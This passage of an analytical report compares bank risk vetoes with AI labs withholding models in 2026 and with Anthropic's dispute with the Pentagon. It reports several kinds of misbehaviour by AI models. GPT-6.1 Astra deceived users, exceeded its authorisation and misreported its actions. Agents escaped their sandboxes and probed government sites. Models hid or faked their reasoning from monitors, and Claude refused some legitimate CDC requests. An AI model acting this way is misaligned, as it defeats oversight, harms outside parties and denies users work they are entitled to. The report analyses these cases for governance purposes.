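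| Bank adds 0.12 to the cost of a trade that goes against the signal | 10.9 |

A risk manager who shares in the profits is barely better than no risk manager. Steeper bonuses for traders also weaken the veto, even if the risk manager doesn't change, because traders become willing to risk rejection for a larger bonus. The model suggests that a company that lets staff earn a lot from a successful launch needs stronger reviewers than one that pays flat salaries.

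The side payments don't have to be bribes. Landier and colleagues describe a trader who can help a lenient risk manager get a better-paid job in trading. The figure of 3.4 assumes that the safer bonus is worth 1, compared with the risk manager's reward of 0.8. Side payments could also undermine OpenAI's proposed dissent reports for training runs.

The remedy in the last row is for the bank to charge more internally for a trade that looks wrong, which gives the risk manager a stronger reason to refuse it. Landier and colleagues note that before 2008 the Swiss bank UBS passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting the price for how they used it. An AI company could make a team with a risky product pay for extra testing from its own budget, so that the team would consider the cost before anyone had to refuse the product.

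Better information makes the veto more effective too. If the signal were right only 60% of the time, a bonus 2.25 times as large for the risky choice as for the safer one would tempt the trader even with an independent risk manager. This is a problem for new technology, where nobody knows much about what will go wrong.

The model leaves out a lot. Its risk manager always makes a decision, whereas the staff at Credit Suisse delayed theirs. The model also treats each trade separately, so the risk manager never has to think about keeping a good relationship with the trader for next year.

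### How risk managers get people to listen

Two risk departments with the same formal powers can differ greatly in influence. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compared two British banks, which it called Saxon and Anglo. Although their risk staff were equally powerful in theory, Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's went largely unnoticed by colleagues outside the risk specialism.

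Saxon's risk managers did four things well. They kept looking for new problems they could help with. They built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that spread their way of thinking to the rest of the bank. They used business managers' knowledge in those tools while keeping control of the design, and they made sure non-specialists could understand the results. Anglo's staff did only some of these well.

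*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) draws on five years of research at two banks in the United Kingdom. It found that risk managers gained influence partly through personal contact with decision-makers and partly through "toolmaking", which means adopting and reworking tools such as reports. Executives have limited attention, and risk managers compete for it with everyone else who presents figures to them.

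This could help reviewers like OpenAI's testers, who had only a vague feeling that something was wrong with GPT-4o. If they had already had a regular one-page report on how the model's behaviour had changed, with a score that product managers had helped define, they would have brought their concerns to the launch meeting in a form people were used to discussing. The supervisors' comparison of eleven firms is consistent with this, since contact with the business was associated with smaller losses.

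But a risk manager who works with product teams every day may come to share their hopes, as Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos suggest. Hall and colleagues studied risk managers' influence rather than losses, so a manager could count as influential in their study while approving nearly everything. A company probably needs reviewers who talk to product teams constantly but whose pay, promotion and next job depend on someone else.

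### Have banks or insurers refused to use AI?

There are very few public records of banks or insurers refusing a specific, profitable use of AI on principle. In the clearest case involving lending, Google refused to build the AI that a financial firm wanted.

The nearest examples are weaker than Google's refusal. In early 2023, JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT. These were precautions over an outside product, not decisions to give up revenue, and JPMorgan later gave its staff an AI assistant of its own. In 2021, the American insurer Lemonade promised never to use AI that judged claimants by their physical features. The promise followed a public outcry over its boast that its software picked up "non-verbal cues" in customers' claim videos. Lemonade denied ever using such a system, so the promise required it to give up little.

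Banks may well refuse more AI uses than they announce. A bank's validators can reject a lending model as unreliable without anyone outside the bank hearing of it. Discrimination law also rules out some uses before anyone makes a moral decision. And a bank gains little from telling customers about a system it considered using on them and rejected. For now, we can learn from banks how vetoes work in general, but almost nothing about which uses of AI a financial company would give up.

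### What carries over to AI companies

Credit Suisse's experience is probably the most relevant to AI labs. The bank measured its exposure to Archegos in dollars, had written limits and a contract that let it act, and still did nothing as the breaches continued. AI labs' thresholds are vaguer than dollar limits, so their staff will find it even easier to grant one more extension. A lab could guard against this by deciding in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and by requiring every exception to have an end date and a named executive's signature. OpenAI's proposal to pause a training run when nobody answers an alert is an example of deciding the response in advance.

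The findings on pay and reporting lines should also apply to AI labs, since they depend more on ordinary ambition than on anything specific to finance. A head of safety whose shares become far more valuable after a successful launch is in a similar position to the risk manager in the third row of the table. This is hard to avoid because AI labs pay many of their staff partly in shares.

AI labs have no real equivalent to some other parts of the banking system, such as banks' data on losses. A bank with 100,000 loans and a default rate of 2% sees 2,000 defaults a year, enough to tell within months whether its model is wrong. An AI lab that has released 20 models without a catastrophe has learned much less. Even if each release had a 13% chance of causing one, the lab would get through all 20 without one about 6% of the time. A reviewer who suspects that the true risk is 1% and a colleague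 who thinks it is zero can't settle their disagreement from the record.

Capital rules give a bank's risk staff another advantage. Suppose a bank must hold $8 million of shareholders' money against a $100 million loan, and the shareholders expect 10% a year. The loan has to earn at least $800,000 a year after other costs, and a riskier loan may have to earn more. This requirement discourages some bad deals before a risk manager sees them, much like the added cost in the last row of the table. No comparable rule requires an AI lab to hold capital in proportion to the harm its next model might do.

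Supervisors can also back up a risk manager who is losing an argument. They can examine a bank's files at any time, so a chief risk officer can warn a trader that the examiners will object. AI labs now have some legal duties in California and the European Union, but they have no equivalent of a bank's permanent examiners. Supervision does not guarantee sound risk management. Supervisors were watching the banks before 2008, and Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had gone without a chief risk officer for most of the previous year.

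Banks could also often reverse a decision gradually. The firms that spotted the mortgage problem in 2006 had months to sell their holdings. An AI lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy. A reviewer who wants to stop the release of weights has to win the argument before they are published.

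The largest difference between banks and AI labs is who gets hurt when a risk is ignored. Credit Suisse's shareholders lost $5.5 billion on Archegos, so the bank had a strong financial reason to listen to its risk staff, and it still didn't. Most victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI lab would be outside the company, so its risk staff would have to argue for limits that mainly protect other people.

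## When have AI labs held back models they could have sold?

When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, it had no products to sell, so it gave up little revenue by being cautious. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back models that customers were ready to pay for. OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its launch and paused training twice. Anthropic offered one model only to selected organisations and postponed training another.

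### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. It planned to put the new model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at carrying out tasks without human help.

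On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch of its newest model. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and how it reported its own actions. The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

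These two faults are worse together. Suppose customers give an agent a million tasks a day, and it exceeds its instructions in 1% of them and conceals a fifth of those breaches. That makes 2,000 hidden breaches a day. Doubling both rates raises that to 8,000.

The model's persistence caused the problem but was also a selling point. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI may have delayed the model partly because of quality, since programmers don't want a coding agent that misreports which files it changed. A company that cared only about sales might therefore have sent it back for more work too.

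But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had similar faults. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on that model on the day of the cancellation. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Even so, it attacked targets that it had described as real.

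GPT-6.1 therefore did worse than a model that had already done worse than earlier ones, although the two comparisons used different tests. If OpenAI's bar is that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one, it prevents further decline but allows the new model to be as flawed as the last. Jain called the bar "extremely high" but did not say what a model must score to pass.

Jain announced the decision, but reports don't say who made it. According to Beaumont, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, so this time an objection seems to have reached someone who could stop the product. The decision probably came from executive judgement rather than the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the problem was how GPT-6.1 behaved, not what it could do. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block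 a launch, and GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of the company doing so.

The timing was bad for business because OpenAI's annual developer conference began the next day, with a keynote by Sam Altman. Jackson reported that users were promising to switch to Anthropic, but they may not have followed through, and OpenAI still had plenty to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

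OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers were using Astra so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company turning customers away loses fewer sales than usual by postponing a better model.

Beaumont called the decision a delay and the Journal called it a cancellation, and both were partly right. Customers never got GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, between one day and two months after the date it had planned for GPT-6.1. The company had said it would keep using GPT-6.1's base model for future versions of GPT-6, so it may have lost little of the work. The best test of its sincerity is how GPT-6.2 did on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed. Much better scores would mean that OpenAI spent the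 time fixing the problem, while similar scores would mean that it lowered its standard for release.

### OpenAI's two pauses in training

Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environments where the company was training or testing them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run and many other jobs that used Astra remained on hold after that. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure systems first.

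OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model partly because of a written threshold. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at that level, so it also tightened its security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

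OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Customers were using it by 11 September. Critical is the highest rating in OpenAI's framework, but it delayed Astra by five weeks at most, while OpenAI permanently withheld GPT-6.1 for not meeting an unpublished standard of behaviour. The short delay isn't necessarily a fault in the framework, since OpenAI judged that it had the necessary safeguards.

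The length of the August pause was a matter of judgement, since the framework didn't set it. OpenAI said that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, and that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If OpenAI has a fixed amount of computing power for that work, it can do about a sixth less of it, which is like losing two months a year. That could easily set the company back more than the two-week pause did.

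OpenAI also wrote a rule for stopping individual runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. The staff on duty don't have to persuade an executive before pausing it, though an agent could still do a lot of damage in an hour.

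The second pause began with a training run on 20 September. In its written safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model got online, so the safety case no longer held. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported.

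*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) suggests that the wider pause started on about 25 September. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, so it stopped the first run for up to 11 days and the rest of the work for about six. It kept selling its existing models throughout, and it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week it stopped the first run.

OpenAI described the condition for resuming in two ways. In its incident report, it said it would confirm that it had closed the gap and then run further attacks on its own system, which an auditor could check. In its public statement, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which only OpenAI can judge. Afterwards it barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet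 access*. A lasting change like this is better evidence of a serious pause than how long the pause lasted. OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

### Anthropic's restricted model and its delayed one

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the restriction, so its leaders made the decision on their own judgement. They didn't plan to put that version on general sale.

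A restricted release costs a lab less than it might seem, because large organisations, which are among its best customers, still get the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models first to selected partners, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

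Three months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model anyway. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the decision was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one.

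Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it had yet met. This was also an executive judgement, since the company adopted the standard at about the same time as it found it fell short. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It may lose more sales from this pause than from the training delay.

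| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | What decided it | How long it lasted | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Skill at exploiting software flaws | Executive judgement | No date for general release | Use by selected organisations and by Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training (announced in August) | A security incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | A written threshold and executive judgement | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Sales and smaller training runs |
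| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A model reached the live internet | A failed safety case, then executive judgement | Up to 11 days | Sales and the launch of two models |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Worse results on two evaluations | Probably executive judgement | For good, but a successor came in November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and work on the same base model |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | A new, higher standard | Executive judgement | At least six weeks | Sales and smaller-scale research |

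Written rules clearly contributed only to OpenAI's two pauses. In the other three cases, a chief executive with different priorities could have released the model without violating any published threshold.

### How much did the labs give up?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. It calls the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks would use up about half its lead.

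Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, however, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026) added in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this was probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic didn't stop its other research. Its staff can use the six weeks to find better training methods, which can help the next model make up much of the lost time.

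Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because a delay can take away much of a company's lead over its rivals while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. The main weakness of restraint by one company is that the company bears most of the loss, while the public benefits little unless other labs slow down too.

The forecasters thought more highly of a smaller promise in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the rapid progress they expect, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All these estimates are highly uncertain. But a short wait before using every new model can matter more than a single long one,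 because each new model helps to build the next.

The commercial cost of holding back a model depends mostly on whether customers wait. Suppose a lab earns $1 billion a week and a new model would raise that by 5%. If every customer stays, a six-week delay costs the lab $300 million. If 2% of its customers leave for a rival and stay away for a year, it loses another $1.04 billion. OpenAI ran that risk when it cancelled GPT-6.1, because people were expecting the model within weeks. Anthropic's customers may not notice a delay to a model that hadn't begun pretraining.

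Outsiders can't easily estimate how much money the labs gave up, but none of these decisions took an existing product off the market. The labs lost future sales, research time and perhaps some customers.

### Is restraint good publicity?

A lab that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that the model is powerful. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of scrapping GPT-6.1 to stir up interest among investors and the public. Siddiqui had earlier been sceptical when Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The company was short of computing power at the time, so a slowdown would have been convenient.

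Jackson replied that many people who work on AI genuinely believe it is dangerous, and that OpenAI must have known when it made the announcement that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety. The shortage of computing power is also a weaker explanation than it looks, because the new monitoring uses additional computing power.

A lab's stated reason for holding back a model is useful evidence of whether it was seeking publicity. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, which is alarming but also flattering. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 deceived people and ignored limits more than the model it was meant to replace, which is poor advertising to companies deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents use their computers. Publicity is therefore a more plausible motive for holding back Mythos Preview than GPT-6.1, although Anthropic's concern about hacking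 could still have been sincere.

Restraint can be sincere and also help the company. Amodei says that when recruits cite a particular safety practice as their reason for joining Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works, one reward for caution is talented staff, so a lab needs less virtue to stay cautious. But the reward depends on what recruits and journalists can see, so a lab has less reason to fund safeguards that nobody outside will notice.

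### A model nobody can buy is still in use

After a lab withholds a model from sale, its engineers still have to run it to test it and continue its training, and its researchers may want it for their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use by company staff and release to customers as separate stages, with a review before a model moves to the next one. A model that fails the review for release may therefore have already passed the review for staff use.

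A lab can benefit from a model without selling it. It can use the model to write code, help train its successor, or produce results that it then sells. The lab therefore gives up less than the full value of the lost sales, and it may even gain an advantage over rivals whose staff have only the models on the market.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described two main worries. One was that as models get better at earning rewards in training, they also get better at cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The other was that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people and programs that monitor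 them, or write a false version of it.

Some of these insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted the labs to stop training new models, and others were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how common these views are among thousands of employees, and people who are worried have more reason to call a reporter. But the sources know about models that outsiders can't test, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

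Keeping a model in-house protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but does much less to protect the public from a model that acts on its own. Unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Jain likewise said of GPT-6.1 that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

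Holding models back may even be dangerous. When a lab doesn't sell a model, the AI Security Institute, rival researchers and millions of users have to rely on the lab for information about its faults instead of discovering them on their own. If labs keep their best models in-house for years, the public could end up knowing the least about the most capable ones.

OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, but it was stronger than the cancellation in one respect. It stopped OpenAI's own staff from using its most capable models with tools, while the cancellation, as OpenAI announced it, only kept GPT-6.1 from customers. Anthropic's 14-day wait also limits internal use, but only for one purpose.

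### Should a company make this decision alone?

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but that the decision shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make. One reason was that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson's broader argument would apply even to a company with a perfect record, because every lab earns more by having the best model on the market. If OpenAI holds back, Anthropic can take its customers, and Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division have a strong incentive to catch up by releasing a risky model. Jackson wants governments to assess each new model and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

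One reader replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. But a government check wouldn't take away a company's power to hold back its own model. OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1 by itself, though it would have needed the government's agreement to release it.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about much else, but both want the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. An agency that could only block sales would have had no authority over the unreleased models that attacked other organisations. The White House is less enthusiastic. After OpenAI announced its September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

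A regulator would also struggle to decide what standard a model must meet. Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions, but Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of measuring these risks is so poor. With GPT-6.1, officials would have had to decide how much deception is too much, and whether to compare the model with GPT-6 Astra or with something safer. They might have made a worse decision than OpenAI did, though they would have made it without a launch to prepare for or customers to lose.

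## What happens when a powerful customer wants the forbidden use?

Governments can press AI companies to loosen their limits as well as tighten them. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses. Within days, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a national security risk.

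### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for them, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. The Department of Defense worked under these terms without treating them as a security risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

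That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two red lines. On weapons, he argued that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. This is a conditional refusal, like Axon's on face recognition, and a better model would weaken it. But better models worsen the problem he raised about surveillance, which is that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

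Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused to lift its restrictions, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would imply that the department couldn't do without a company it was also threatening to label a danger.

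Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

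### The government's case

The government mainly argues that elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. An army that buys trucks doesn't ask the manufacturer where it may drive them, and a commander who had to follow each supplier's own rules would have a hard time planning. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either use, so the dispute was partly about who gets to decide.

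The government also worried about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted "an operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call them in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. If that account is right, officers could reasonably object to that arrangement, because an urgent operation can't wait for a company's reply.

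Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

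Thayer (2026) put the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential military software keeping control over lawful uses.

The argument from elected authority is strong when a company sells a product and then interferes with an operation, but much weaker when the company explains in advance what it won't sell, because the department can buy from somebody else. Limiting the department to lawful uses is also less of a safeguard than it seems, since on a classified network the department's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and a court may never hear about it. If Amodei is right that the law has a gap, permission for every lawful use includes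 uses Congress hasn't yet considered.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The department had used two laws against it, and the law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges to each go to a different court. The narrower law covers the department's most sensitive systems, and the other covers purchasing across the federal government.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The narrower law concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company such an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had not seriously considered milder measures. The department conceded that Hegseth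 had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

An email from Michael was especially awkward for the government. On 2 March he had described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the wording of a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of the supplier might justify the designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation under the broader law. That law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate"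 a product to stop it from working, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might do this to Claude, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't allow the government to blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

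Both rulings can stand because the courts interpreted different laws. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, blocks the wider ban. The appeals court's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

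### How much money was at risk?

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the government's punishment could cost Anthropic far more. The company told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company about the government's actions, and one partner had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

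These are Anthropic's own estimates, and estimating a larger loss helped its case. In April the D.C. Circuit noted that Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges also saw some evidence that refusing had been good for business, since Amodei had told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Anthropic's app was second in the App Store.

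The red lines put an estimated $100 million or more a year at risk, and would have put several billion at risk if the government had been able to enforce everything it announced. Anthropic's exposure is probably between those figures, because the surviving designation covers contractors' work for the department but not their other business.

For the next company, the cost of refusing depends mostly on how likely it thinks punishment is. Suppose refusing would lose it a $100 million contract, and a designation would cost another $3 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $400 million if the company thinks the chance of a designation is 10%, and $1.6 billion if it thinks the chance is 50%. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face this choice. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked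 for a rehearing. The appeals court's ruling therefore raises the expected cost of refusing for every military supplier, even if Anthropic never changes its own red lines.

### A limit Anthropic couldn't enforce

Anthropic had very little veto power, although the public argument was about it. To protect Claude, the company normally trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. The version for national security customers had only a weak form of the safeguards. Software recorded risk scores for users' requests, but it couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

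Anthropic also couldn't read the department's requests, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If officials had used Claude to search millions of Americans' records, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak.

Anthropic's one technical power was over future models, because it trains each new version and could teach it to refuse certain work. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on this point because, it reasoned, the department can't keep using old models forever. Lin gave it less weight because the department and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and because any other AI supplier could tamper with its own models too.

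A limit that a company trains into a model applies even when nobody is monitoring how the model is used, but it can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military unit under attack couldn't wait for a fix the way a public health agency probably can.

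Anthropic's limited ability to enforce its red lines helped it in court. The government first claimed that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, then stopped pressing the point after Anthropic showed that it couldn't. The ability to monitor the department's requests and cut off service would have made the red lines much stronger, but it would also have given the government much better reason to worry. A customer that needs reliable software therefore has good reason to reject the tools that would make a limit enforceable. One compromise would be to let the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, examine the logs and report breaches to Congress. Anthropic would then be unable to see or interrupt operations.

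The contract term still had some value. Government lawyers take contracts seriously, and an official asked to break one has grounds to object. The department also wouldn't have fought so hard over a restriction it thought it could ignore, although it may have been fighting partly over the principle.

### OpenAI's contract with the department

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. It published parts of the contract, which allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, with some limits. OpenAI described three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

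The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than that description. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the department can't weaken the limit later by rewriting them. But the department would still usually interpret those rules first.

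After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI changed the wording on surveillance within days. The department agreed not to use the models intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This limit is clearer, but the word "intentionally" could still allow an analyst to collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

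OpenAI appears to have more technical control than Anthropic had. It said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controls, and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances would be involved. It could also end the contract if the department broke the terms. Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater" in a message to staff that leaked soon afterwards. He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the customer to OpenAI, but the criticism may be partly right. A request to match names across two databases looks much the same whether the purpose is to find tax fraud or to track protesters, so a filter that checks only the request may not detect a breach.

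### Google's agreement and its employees

Google hasn't published its contract for classified work, so the evidence is weaker. The technology news site The Information reported in late April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the department use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The reported wording says the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

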